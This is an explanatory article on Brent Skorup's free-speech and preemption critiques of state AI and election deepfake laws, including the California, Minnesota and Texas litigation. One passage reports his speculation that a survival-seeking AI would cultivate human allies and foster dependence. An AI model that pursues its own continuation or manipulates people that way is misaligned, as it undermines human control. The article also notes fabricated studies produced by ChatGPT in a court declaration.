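# Brent Skorup's free-market critiques of AI regulation and state AI laws

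## Brent Skorup and his writing on AI law

Brent Skorup is an American lawyer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, who writes about technology and the limits of government power. Since 2023 he has written and spoken about artificial intelligence and the laws that American states are passing to control it. He has argued that some of these laws restrict speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that at least one conflicts with federal law. He has also written about older rules on who may give legal help, which could keep useful AI services from people who need them. His body of work on AI is small, and much of it is co-authored.

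### Career

Skorup studied economics at Wheaton College and law at George Mason University. He was a legal clerk at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone and wireless services, and at the Energy and Commerce Committee of the US House of Representatives, which oversees the FCC. He later became director of research at the Information Economy Project, a law and economics centre at George Mason. He held that post when he wrote his first long paper with Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at the same university. Thierer and Skorup (2013) traced the privileges government had granted communications and technology firms in *A History of Cronyism and Capture in the Information Technology Sector*. They warned that policymakers who hand out favours "usually expect something in return".

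Skorup then joined Mercatus as a senior research fellow. The Mercatus Center's profile page, *Brent Skorup*, lists his fields as transportation technology, telecommunications, aviation and wireless policy. He spent much of his time on drones, and ranked the states by their readiness for drone deliveries in 2022 and 2023. He also sat on advisory bodies in Texas on self-driving vehicles and urban air travel.

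He is now a legal fellow in Cato's Robert A. Levy Center for Constitutional Studies, which files briefs in court cases. The Cato Institute's page on him, also titled *Brent Skorup*, lists different fields: free speech, technology law, the Fourth Amendment (which limits government searches), regulation and property law. Neither institution dates his move from Mercatus to Cato, but it happened between October 2023, when Mercatus published a policy brief of his, and October 8, 2024, by which time the programme for the symposium *The Future of Law in an AI World* (2024) listed him at Cato. The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, ran the symposium.

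### AI writing at Mercatus

Skorup wrote about AI repeatedly while at Mercatus, before he joined Cato, although Mercatus did not list it among his fields. His work there includes the October 2023 policy brief, essays in the magazine *Discourse* and the newsletter *Digital Spirits*, a three-part radio interview on regulating AI, another on an AI bill from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, and a podcast on copyright and AI training.

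Most of his longer pieces from that year are about what governments might do with AI. Researchers use the word "alignment" for the problem of making AI systems act in line with human interests, but Skorup's *AI Alignment and Future Threats* (2023) applied it to governments. He wrote that the main alignment problem of the past century was "constraining state surveillance, power and violence". Officials have long been able to cut off a dissident's bank account or hunt for posts they want removed, but having to do this by hand limited how often they did it. Skorup argued that AI makes it much easier. As evidence he cited Canadian officials who shut down protesters' bank accounts without a court order, and Los Angeles officials who in 2020 authorised water and electricity shutoffs at premises they believed to be breaking lockdown rules. By his own account such shutoffs were manual work, so these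 cases support his claim that democratic governments will use such powers, but his claim that AI will make the practice common was a forecast.

One of his proposals is slightly at odds with his later work. He wanted warrants for police drones, but he also asked lawmakers to set a minimum altitude, "say, 200 feet", to restrain private drone operators, including people gathering news. He defended this as protection for landowners' property and privacy. The limit would still restrict private conduct before anyone had suffered harm, so his objection to AI laws cannot apply to every rule of that kind.

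The policy brief has a narrower audience, the advisory bodies that several governors and legislatures had set up to study AI. Skorup (2023), in *State AI Task Forces Need to Protect Civil Liberties*, gave them four subjects to work on:

- **Private video.** State agencies should generally need a warrant or court order before they acquire footage from doorbell cameras or self-driving cars.
- **Compulsory cameras.** Cities such as Atlanta and Houston had required some businesses to install cameras and give police access to the recordings. Skorup thought this probably unconstitutional, and relied on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court treated the compulsory installation of cable television equipment on private property as a taking of that property.
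- **Banks and tax audits.** Task forces should recommend policies against political or selective use of AI in closing bank accounts and choosing whom to audit.
- **Purchased data.** An official who answers to voters, such as a state attorney general, should approve any state purchase of commercially available personal information.

The proposals on video are specific enough to write into a statute. For banks, the Mercatus Center brief calls only for "policies to promote fairness" and does not specify whether a state should regulate the banks, the officials who pressure them, or both.

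Skorup engaged most closely with the debate over catastrophic risk in a 2023 essay for *Discourse*, which appears on the Mercatus Center's site as *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*. He was arguing against proposals to pause AI development. He granted that AI might carry "large mortal risks", and compared it with motor vehicles, which had killed more than 350,000 people on American roads in a decade without being banned. But he doubted that AI would cause human extinction. He argued that an AI system clever enough to want to survive would know that it needed people to pay for its servers and repair its cables, and would expect people to fight back if it attacked them, so it would do better to reward human allies. He therefore thought the more likely danger was "human domestication", in which most people grow comfortable and dependent while a minority are shut out of banks, flights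 and jobs.

The argument depends on machines continuing to need human upkeep. Skorup did not say how long they would need it. In the same essay, he expected robots to take over work in kitchens and warehouses, which suggests the need could shrink.

Skorup argued that a pause on AI would bind only commercial AI, because no military would stop while its rivals continued. He cited drones as a precedent. American forces had flown drones weighing more than three tons for 20 years, while in 2023 Walmart needed two licensed operators for each drone delivery and, in Florida, could fly no farther than a mile. The comparison is good evidence that safety rules can hold back a civilian industry while military use advances, but it does little to show whether the rules were worthwhile, because Skorup gave no figures for the accidents they may have prevented.

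### His AI work in date order

- **March 2023:** "AI in Medicine: Companies and Stories to Watch", in *Digital Spirits*.
- **April 2023:** *AI Alignment and Future Threats*, first published in *Discourse*.
- **2023:** *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, also in *Discourse*.
- **October 2023:** *State AI Task Forces Need to Protect Civil Liberties*, the Mercatus policy brief.
- **October 2024:** "Welcoming Our AI Overlords and Improving Americans' Access to Justice", a paper with the lawyer Anastasia Boden for the Federalist Society symposium, on AI legal help and the rules that hinder it.
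- **Late 2024:** *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech*, in the magazine Reason, an op-ed on state laws against AI-made election media.
- **March 2026:** *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiff-Appellees*, by Berry, Skorup and Rutzick (2026), which asks a federal appeals court to uphold a ruling against a California law on deceptive election content.
- **Undated:** talks to Federalist Society student chapters at Arizona State and the University of New Hampshire, both on whether AI leads to prosperity or to a surveillance state.

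Only the brief certainly dates from 2025 or 2026, though Skorup may well have published or spoken more in those years. Cato also says he has testified as a technology and legal expert before several state legislatures, but it doesn't name the bills, so it is unclear whether any of that testimony concerned AI.

Skorup's focus changed around the time he changed jobs. In 2023 he mostly asked states to restrain their own use of AI. From October 2024 on, he wrote mostly about the restraints states placed on everyone else. He still discussed surveillance in the student talks, and in both periods he distrusted officials with power over speech and information.

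Of the later pieces, the op-ed is the most direct evidence of Skorup's own views. He wrote the symposium paper with Boden. The 2026 document is an amicus brief, a legal argument that a non-party files in a case. It presents Cato's position, and Skorup wrote it with Sam Rutzick and Thomas Berry, a Cato colleague who was the lead lawyer. Its history of when courts hold publishers liable for other people's words relies on a 2020 law review article by Skorup and Jennifer Huddleston, who now works on technology policy at Cato.

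### Rules before the harm and law after it

Much of the dispute over state AI laws is about timing. Suppose someone makes a deepfake of a candidate for mayor taking a bribe. A deepfake is realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. A state could ban the posting of misleading videos about candidates. That ban would be an **ex ante rule**, one that people must meet before they release a product or make a statement, whether or not harm follows. Whoever posts the bribe video would break the law at once, even if forty people see it and none of them believes it.

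The state could instead rely on **ex post enforcement**, which means applying laws such as those against fraud or defamation after harm has occurred. The candidate would then sue over a video already online. To win, the candidate would have to show that viewers would take the video as fact and that it was false and damaging. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a candidate for office must also prove that the person responsible knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A defamation suit over an obvious parody would therefore fail.

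The best reason for a rule that applies beforehand is that a defamation suit can take years, and the election may be weeks away. The ban works sooner, but it can catch jokes and harmless edits along with the frauds, and cautious people will not post things they have every right to post. A court can still punish a breach of the ban only after someone has posted the video, but it needs to find only that the person posted it, whereas a defamation suit requires a damaging falsehood.

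According to the Reason Foundation's *Deepfakes, AI, and existing laws*, most state laws on election deepfakes allow the video if it carries a clear disclosure or watermark. These laws are still ex ante rules, because the maker must add the label before posting, but they are milder than a ban because the speaker can comply without giving up the message.

The strictest kind of ex ante rule is a **licensing regime**, which makes an activity unlawful without prior government permission. The most relevant example for Skorup's work with Boden is the practice of law. States treat giving legal services without a lawyer's licence as an offence, the unauthorized practice of law, and software that answers legal questions may fall under it. Critics of licensing often warn of **regulatory capture**, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. An established company may welcome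 an expensive licence if the cost keeps smaller rivals out.

**Preemption**, the displacement of state law by federal law, gives a court a reason to block a state's AI law without deciding the free speech question. The 2026 brief bases its preemption argument on Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others.

### Legal and economic objections

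Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, also a free-market research organisation, and Huddleston oppose many of the same laws as their former co-author, but they argue mainly from economics. In *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, Thierer told Pluribus News that 2026 would produce a "crazy-quilt" of state chatbot policies and that competition, innovation and speech would all suffer. Huddleston and Gardner (2026), in *No, We Shouldn't Ban AI Chatbots*, object that a statute's definitions stay fixed while the technology changes, so a ban could block useful products, including some not yet invented. These are reasons to think a law unwise, but a legislature may weigh them against the harm it wants to prevent and still pass the law. Skorup's op-ed and the Cato brief concern whether the state has the power to pass the law at all. If Section 230 displaces a statute, a judge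 must set the statute aside, whatever its benefits. The two kinds of argument overlap. Berry and colleagues close with the cost of complying with many different state rules, and Thierer expects First Amendment suits against the more onerous chatbot laws, though he thinks the courts will need years to resolve them.

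## The free speech case against state deepfake laws

Skorup made his constitutional objection most directly in the Reason op-ed, which he wrote after a federal judge blocked most of California's election deepfake law in October 2024. By then, nearly a third of states had passed election deepfake laws with bipartisan support. Most of these laws relied on civil penalties. Skorup focused on Texas and Minnesota, which make some election deepfakes a crime, and on California, where he expected "a potential litigation frenzy".

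Skorup objected that the laws used vague terms, threatened people with prison for political speech and did too little to protect parody. California's law, AB 2839, also let anyone who received a deceptive video sue the person who distributed it and recover attorney's fees. He argued that such laws would deter far more speech than they should. But he wrote that some deepfake laws may survive, "particularly if they only require clear and simple disclosures".

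### One repost under three laws

Suppose two weeks before an election for governor, a user on X finds a video of a candidate boasting that she has never read a bill. Someone made it with AI as a joke, but the copy going around has no label. The user knows it is fake and reposts it, hoping to turn voters against the candidate. The three statutes treat this user very differently.

| | Texas | Minnesota | California (AB 2839) |
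|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct covered** | Creating a fake video and causing its release | Disseminating fake video, audio or images, or agreeing to | Distributing or republishing deceptive audio or visual media |
| **State of mind** | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowledge or reckless disregard that the item is fake, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowledge that the content is false, or reckless disregard for the truth |
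| **Period** | Within 30 days of an election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts | 120 days before an election, and for some content 60 days after |
| **Parody** | No express exemption | No express exemption | Exempt if labelled |
| **Consequence** | Up to a year in jail | Up to 90 days in jail, or five years for some repeat offenders; candidates forfeit office | Court orders, damages and attorney's fees |

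Under the Texas *Election Code*, a person commits an offence only by both creating the deepfake video and causing its release, so a user who just reshares it does not. Skorup limited his warning about resharing to Minnesota and California, but he described the Texas law as a ban on synthetic media meant to influence an election, which makes it sound broader than it is.

Skorup also misreported a court ruling when he wrote that a state appellate court had declared the Texas deepfake law unconstitutional in September 2024. McClure's (2024) majority opinion for Texas's highest criminal court in that case, *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford*, was about a different subsection of the same statute, one that makes it a crime to misstate the source of a campaign message. The court did not strike down the deepfake subsection. Prosecutors had accused a Democratic activist of sending text messages in the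 name of Republican candidates, according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024).

The ruling still partly supports Skorup. Both subsections require an intent to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", and in the sentence he quoted, the court criticised that phrase for covering almost all political speech. But the court also objected that the provision it was reviewing covered anonymous and truthful messages. The deepfake offence covers only videos made to deceive, so a court could uphold it without contradicting the earlier decision.

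Users have the most to fear in Minnesota. Skorup thought that resharing a deepfake "might suffice" for an offence there, and a case has since supported him. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice and labelled it as parody. Elon Musk shared it on X without the label, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, shared Musk's post. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, writing for the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) agreed that the law arguably prohibited Franson's unlabelled repost but said it did not prohibit Kohls's labelled original.

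Minnesota's law didn't cover Kohls because it defines a deepfake as something "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it, and a reasonable person wouldn't believe a video labeled as parody. The statute therefore protects parody more than Skorup acknowledged, though not explicitly. His complaint about vagueness is half right, because the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines "deep fake" at some length but doesn't define "disseminate". He was right about the five-year sentence, which applies to someone convicted again within five years.

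Any viewer could sue the user under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), which counts anyone who sees or hears the video as a "recipient", as Skorup warned. The viewer would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If the viewer lost a claim for damages, the user would collect attorney's fees, which might discourage weak claims. But in a suit for a court order to take the video down, only a winning plaintiff could recover fees.

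Skorup wrongly wrote that AB 2839 had no express exemption for social media companies, and that they could therefore owe damages. The law exempts "interactive computer services", a federal term that covers social media, and separately protects websites from damages for content they did not create. The lawsuits he predicted would have been against the people who made and shared the videos.

### Prior restraint and strict scrutiny

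A prior restraint stops speech before the public can hear it. The usual examples are censors' licences and court orders against publication, and American courts distrust both. Prior restraints are a narrower category than ex ante rules, which may leave people free to publish and then punish them for it. Skorup wrote that AB 2839 was "apparently designed to function as a prior restraint". As evidence, he quoted a nonprofit official who had helped draft the bill and hoped people would "not do it in the first place".

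The quotation proves little, since most penalties are meant to deter. The laws' provisions on court orders are better evidence. AB 2839 allowed any recipient of a video to ask a judge to prohibit its further distribution. Minnesota's law goes further by letting prosecutors, candidates and the person depicted seek an order against anyone "reasonably believed to be about to violate" it. A judge could use that power to block a video that nobody has seen. Skorup did not mention this provision, although it fits his description better than anything in the California statute.

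Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that a law restricting speech by its content serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Election deepfake laws face this test because a court must look at what a video shows to decide whether they apply. A deepfake does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honours and refused to treat false statements as a category the state may punish at will, though defamation and fraud remain punishable.

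### Kohls v. Bonta

Governor Gavin Newsom had publicly criticised Musk's post of the Harris video, and he signed AB 2839 on September 17, 2024. Kohls sued the same day. California replied that the law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and that its exemption protected satire.

On October 2, Judge John Mendez granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends enforcement while a case continues. He found that AB 2839 probably violated the First Amendment because it restricted too much speech and forced people to add labels. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, then joined the case, and both sides asked for a final ruling without a trial.

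Mendez ruled for the humorists on August 29, 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, which satisfied the first half of the test. The state's examples included automated phone calls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote.

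California lost the second half because AB 2839 reached too far. The law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one, which the judge treated as viewpoint discrimination. It also went well beyond defamation and fraud. A plaintiff did not have to be the person depicted, and had to show only that the video was "reasonably likely" to injure someone, not that it had.

The judge listed narrower measures that California could have tried. It could have limited suits to candidates whom a falsehood had actually harmed, banned only false statements about matters such as the date and place of voting, or paid for public education about AI. Strict scrutiny required California to show that these measures would fail, and it had not done so.

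Mendez also found the law too vague. Skorup had objected that AB 2839 left "distribution" undefined, but Mendez was more troubled by the term "electoral prospects". He imagined a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might win some voters and lose others, so nobody could know beforehand whether it broke the law. When he asked California's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

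The judgment protects only the three plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839, so it does not cover the imaginary user who reposted the candidate's boast. Another court would probably find the reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page kept by Kohls's lawyers, California did not appeal the 2024 injunction. It is unclear whether the state appealed the final judgment on AB 2839. The Cato brief concerns a companion law, AB 2655.

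### Labels and Skorup's concession

The 2025 judgment makes Skorup's concession about disclosure harder to rely on. AB 2839 exempted parody only if it carried a notice that it had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". On a video, the notice had to be at least as large as the largest other text and stay on screen throughout. The judge wrote that a compulsory notice "would kill the joke" and found that this one would often fill the screen.

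An oversized notice is plainly not the "clear and simple" disclosure Skorup had in mind, so this finding alone would not undermine his concession. But California offered to drop the size requirement, and Mendez still refused to let the rule stand. He held that strict scrutiny applies whenever the state compels a label on non-commercial speech, even if the label is purely factual. He also objected that the remaining rule would make satirists label their work while more harmful fakes carried no label.

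The second objection suggests that California might do better with a short label on all deceptive election media. Mendez did not say that such a law would be constitutional, and a satirist would object to a small compulsory label for the same reason as a large one. Skorup wrote only that disclosure laws "may survive", which is still possible. After this judgment, a state would need evidence that its label is both necessary and brief.

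### The Minnesota cases

Minnesota's law is still in force, and the challenges to it have so far failed on procedural grounds. Kohls and Franson sued in September 2024. The district court refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025, and the appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026. Kohls labelled his videos, so he could not show that the law threatened him and therefore lacked standing. Franson had standing, but she had waited more than 16 months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for as a legislator. Colloton expressly declined to give "guidance" on whether the law is constitutional.

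The decision leaves satirists in Minnesota in much the same position as those in California. A label protects them, so a cautious satirist will add one even if it spoils the joke. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) disputed even that protection in its petition for a rehearing. It argued that the word "parody" appeared in the title of Kohls's video, not in the video itself, and that the statute has no exception for accompanying labels. Clips easily lose their titles when people share them, as happened with Musk's post.

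The appeals court refused to rehear the case. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that the suit is on hold for possible coordination with one by Musk's company X Corp. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that in December 2025 the district judge ruled that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim because it had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with intent to influence an election. X amended its complaint. In the latest step reported, the state's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

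### A fake on the eve of a vote

There seems to be no direct reply to Skorup's op-ed. The closest is a defence of the California laws by Common Cause, a group that campaigns on voting and elections. It points out that AB 2839 applied only to content that would deceive a reasonable person and only to people who acted with malice, and concludes that the law did not restrict obvious jokes. But jokes are not always obvious. The Minnesota case included evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting US senator had thought the Harris video realistic.

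The slowness of defamation suits is a better argument for these laws, since damages paid after an election cannot change its result. Texas used this argument to defend its law on the source of campaign messages, telling the court that "the damage is done once the message is relayed". The judges acknowledged that this may sometimes be true, but they ruled against Texas because its law also covered messages that were neither false nor misleading. AB 2839 addressed the delay by giving cases brought under it priority in court, which ordinary defamation suits do not get.

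The argument is strongest if late fakes change how people vote, but the court had limited evidence on whether they do. California's expert said that deepfakes can alter voters' choices, keep some people from voting and spread too fast for governments to counter. Mendez accepted that they pose a risk, but his judgment contains no estimate of how many votes any deepfake has changed. The humorists' expert answered that X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, and its chatbot Grok already work at scale. This is evidence that the tools are widely used, but not that a correction reaches most viewers before they vote.

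Minnesota's attorney general submitted as evidence a declaration from the researcher Jeff Hancock, who concluded that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. The declaration cited studies that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded it.

The New Hampshire phone calls are the clearest example of the harm that defenders fear, but a state could ban them with a narrower law than AB 2839. A rule against tricking people out of voting would cover them, and Mendez suggested roughly that kind of law. The Texas deepfake offence would miss them because it applies only to video. Narrower laws also carry some legal risk. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected a Minnesota group that discourages voting by people with felony convictions who are not in prison (Cox, 2026, *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons*).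 That case involved a different state law on election falsehoods.

Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI* (2024) found no sign, as of May 2024, that anyone had enforced the earliest deepfake laws, which Texas and California passed in 2019. Skorup therefore had no prosecutions to cite when he warned about jail, and the laws' supporters couldn't point to a fake that those laws had stopped.

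## The case against different AI rules in every state

AB 2655, the companion law to AB 2839, targeted the platforms that carry election deepfakes rather than the people who make and share them. The Cato brief argues that Section 230 displaces AB 2655, and it also warns of a patchwork of differing state laws that apply at once to a nationwide service. That warning has become a standard objection to state AI laws of every kind, including many that Section 230 does not affect.

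### What AB 2655 required

The law covered social media, video sites, search engines and advertising networks with at least a million users in California. If a user reposted the fake video of the candidate for governor on X, the company would have had to follow the steps that Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues (2026) set out in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*. X had to give California residents a tool to report the video, and reply within 36 hours describing any action it had taken. If it decided that the video met the statutory definition, it had to remove it within 72 hours of the report, and then remove any identical or very similar copy that it discovered or that someone pointed out. The duty to remove videos about candidates began 120 days before an election, and for about two months before that X only had to label them.

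If X missed a deadline, or if the candidate disagreed with its decision, she could ask a court to order the video's removal. State and local prosecutors could do the same. Nobody could sue X under AB 2655 for wrongly removing a video. The law exempted satire and parody but did not define them, so X would have had to decide whether a joke video still qualified after it lost its label and someone passed it off as real.

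### Why Section 230 displaced it

Under Section 230, no online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a defamatory image, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform. Section 230 also bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with this rule. The only disputed question about AB 2655 was whether it treated platforms as publishers.

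Judge Mendez, who also heard the challenge to AB 2839, ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025 that Section 230 preempted AB 2655. He reasoned that removing content is a publisher's function, that labeling it resembles editing, and that the reporting tool existed to serve the removal and labeling duties. He also relied on a separate part of Section 230, which protects services that give users the technical means to restrict objectionable material. Under AB 2655, a platform could be sued if its reporting tool did not satisfy the state. Mendez concluded that no part of the law could survive on its own.

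The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) stops the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video platform Rumble. Mendez decided the case under Section 230, so he did not rule on whether the law also violated the First Amendment. California had answered the First Amendment challenge much as it did for AB 2839, by defending the law as a measure against harmful lies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

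The humorists in the case do not run platforms, so California made a separate agreement with them. Mendez approved it in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). The state promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The promise lapses if an appeals court vacates the judgment, but a court might still strike down the law because the free speech claims would remain undecided.

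### The Cato brief

Berry and colleagues filed their brief in the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on March 18, 2026. Most of it responds to California's claim that AB 2655 treated platforms as distributors. In traditional defamation law, a newspaper is liable for what it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is usually liable only if it knows what it is selling. California argued that a platform that has received a report is like a bookseller who has been warned.

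Cato replies in its brief that courts had blurred this distinction long before Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. In 1933, for example, Florida's Supreme Court held that a newspaper was not liable for reprinting a news agency's story unless it had been negligent. Later courts extended similar protection to broadcasters. These rulings help Cato less than the brief suggests, because they mostly protected businesses that did not know they were spreading a falsehood, and AB 2655 applied only after a report. Two later rulings help Cato more. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects distributors even after they receive notice, and California's own Supreme Court agreed in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). Neither binds the Ninth Circuit.

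The patchwork argument is that if California can avoid Section 230 by calling platforms distributors, other states will use the same reasoning to pass their own takedown laws. Republican states might require platforms to remove some sexual or LGBTQ content, while Democratic states might require them to remove medical misinformation or hate speech. Few companies could keep track of dozens of speech codes, so lawful speech would disappear.

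Cato has published two versions of that last step. Its case summary, *Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, predicts "hasty removal of lawful speech", and a Cato press statement presents the phrase as a quotation from the brief. But the filed brief predicts "widespread state regulation and removal of lawful speech". The summary's wording makes the mechanism clearer, because a platform in a hurry will delete a doubtful post rather than take the time to check it.

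### Testing the chain

Berry and colleagues did not name a second state with a takedown law like California's, so their argument starts with a prediction. They could have made the risk of conflict more concrete by citing a 2021 Texas law that bars the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. A platform that deleted faked political content to comply with California's law might have to defend the deletion in Texas. The Supreme Court considered the Texas law in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which the brief cites on a different point.

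Most differences between state laws still allow a company to obey both. If one state gives platforms 72 hours to remove content and another gives them 48, a platform can comply with both laws by removing it within 48. It must either apply the strictest state's rule nationwide or build a separate system for each state. Both options are costly, and the first lets one state's legislature decide what people in other states can see.

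The prediction about removals has better support. A platform could face a lawsuit under AB 2655 for leaving a post up but not for taking one down, so deletion was the safer choice. Many posts would also have been hard to judge. Kurtzberg and colleagues give the example of a five-second clip in which JD Vance says that "sometimes the shoe fits" when Democrats call Republicans anti-union. The clip stops just before he exempts himself and Donald Trump. Vance spoke every word, but the cut changes his meaning, and it is unclear whether AB 2655 covered the clip.

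In deciding whether an injunction would serve the public interest, Mendez accepted that platforms would censor too much to avoid liability. This finding was not part of his reasoning on preemption. He was also predicting how platforms would behave, and gave no count of posts they had wrongly removed.

In describing its workload, X says it carries about 170 billion posts a year and received 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, but those reports covered every kind of complaint worldwide. Mendez also found that at least 866 people would qualify as candidates in 2026. X's own breakdown of that figure includes 539 county and city clerks, whom AB 2655 covered as election officials, which leaves about 330 candidates. But the law also covered "elected officials" without defining the term, which could add hundreds of thousands of people across the country, so the judge's wider concern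 about scale still holds.

AB 2655's penalties were lighter than the brief implies. The brief warns of "contempt sanctions or damages", but the law itself provided only for court orders and similar relief. A platform could leave a disputed video up, wait for a judge to rule and then comply. It would have to pay its lawyers, but it would not owe the candidate damages simply for guessing wrong. How much lawful speech platforms would have removed therefore depends partly on how often politicians would have sued, which nobody knows.

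### California's appeal

California asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law in January 2026, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. As X quotes the state's brief, California makes three further arguments:

- AB 2655 left platforms "no editorial discretion", so it did not treat them as publishers.
- Platforms had to respond to reports but did not have to monitor what users posted.
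- Any penalty would punish a failure to obey a statute, not a decision about publishing.

The first argument leaves out the work of deciding which videos the law covers, and California's own lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris parody. The second is hard to reconcile with the duty to find and remove copies. The third would leave little of Section 230, because a state could avoid it by writing any duty into a statute. The Ninth Circuit has repeatedly described removing other people's posts as publishing, so California has a difficult case. The state Senate's Judiciary Committee had warned that a Section 230 challenge was likely.

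The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled, and no court is known to have cited the Cato brief. If the judges side with X, it will be hard to tell whether Cato influenced them, because NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, also argued that Section 230 displaces AB 2655 and that takedown systems lead to excessive removal. Several free-market groups also made the Section 230 argument, according to WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026).

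### Where Section 230 stops

Suppose the user had asked a chatbot to make the video of the candidate. Section 230 would still protect X for hosting it, but the company behind the chatbot would have a weaker claim to protection. The law covers only information from "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The user supplied a request, while the model produced the face, the voice and perhaps the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it does not protect AI-generated output of this kind. A developer could reply that its model is a tool, like editing software, and that the user chose what the video would show. The statute does not specify how much a user must contribute for that argument to succeed.

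The person who reposts the video may have a better defence than the chatbot company. Section 230 protects users as well as services, and *Barrett* concerned a woman who reposted someone else's article.

Section 230 is even less relevant to laws on automated decisions. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Section 230 protects companies from being held responsible for what other people post, so it would not help a bank that refuses a loan because of an AI score. A company could still complain that Colorado's rules differ from those of other states, but it would need a legal reason other than Section 230 for a judge to set them aside.

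One possibility is the constitutional doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce. Berry and colleagues quote a 1997 ruling in which a court in New York predicted "a welter of inconsistent laws", and a 2001 article by Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes. They use the article for its warning about compliance costs, but Goldsmith and Sykes argued overall that the doctrine leaves states more freedom to regulate the internet than many courts had assumed. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork sold in the state, even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. A business therefore cannot defeat a state law merely by showing that other states have different ones.

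Skorup does not appear to have taken a public position on Colorado's law or on a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The brief asks a court to apply a 1996 federal statute, so it does not commit him to supporting a new one. A national rule could also lead platforms to remove lawful images, a problem that concerned him in his work on deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The deadline is the same in every state, but platforms rushing to meet it may still delete lawful images.

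### Federal attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. The order criticised Colorado's law by name, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The White House sent Congress recommendations for a preemption law in March 2026. That month Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would displace some state AI laws and end Section 230, the basis of Cato's case against AB 2655. The lack of a federal standard was still a problem for campaigns in September 2026, when the lawyer Matthew Shapanka wrote in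 *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

### The case for state laws

In a December 2025 essay, data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier argued against a moratorium, saying that states can act faster than Congress and try different approaches. They gave little weight to complaints about compliance, since makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already deal with state rules, and large AI companies already adapt to stricter rules in Europe.

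The point about Europe is a good one for the largest companies, but it has little bearing on a small firm with no compliance staff. Cars are a less helpful comparison because federal vehicle safety standards generally displace state standards that differ from them, which is close to what supporters of preemption want for AI.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium in a May 2025 letter to Congress. They said it would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. The laws they wanted to keep included those on deepfakes meant to mislead voters.

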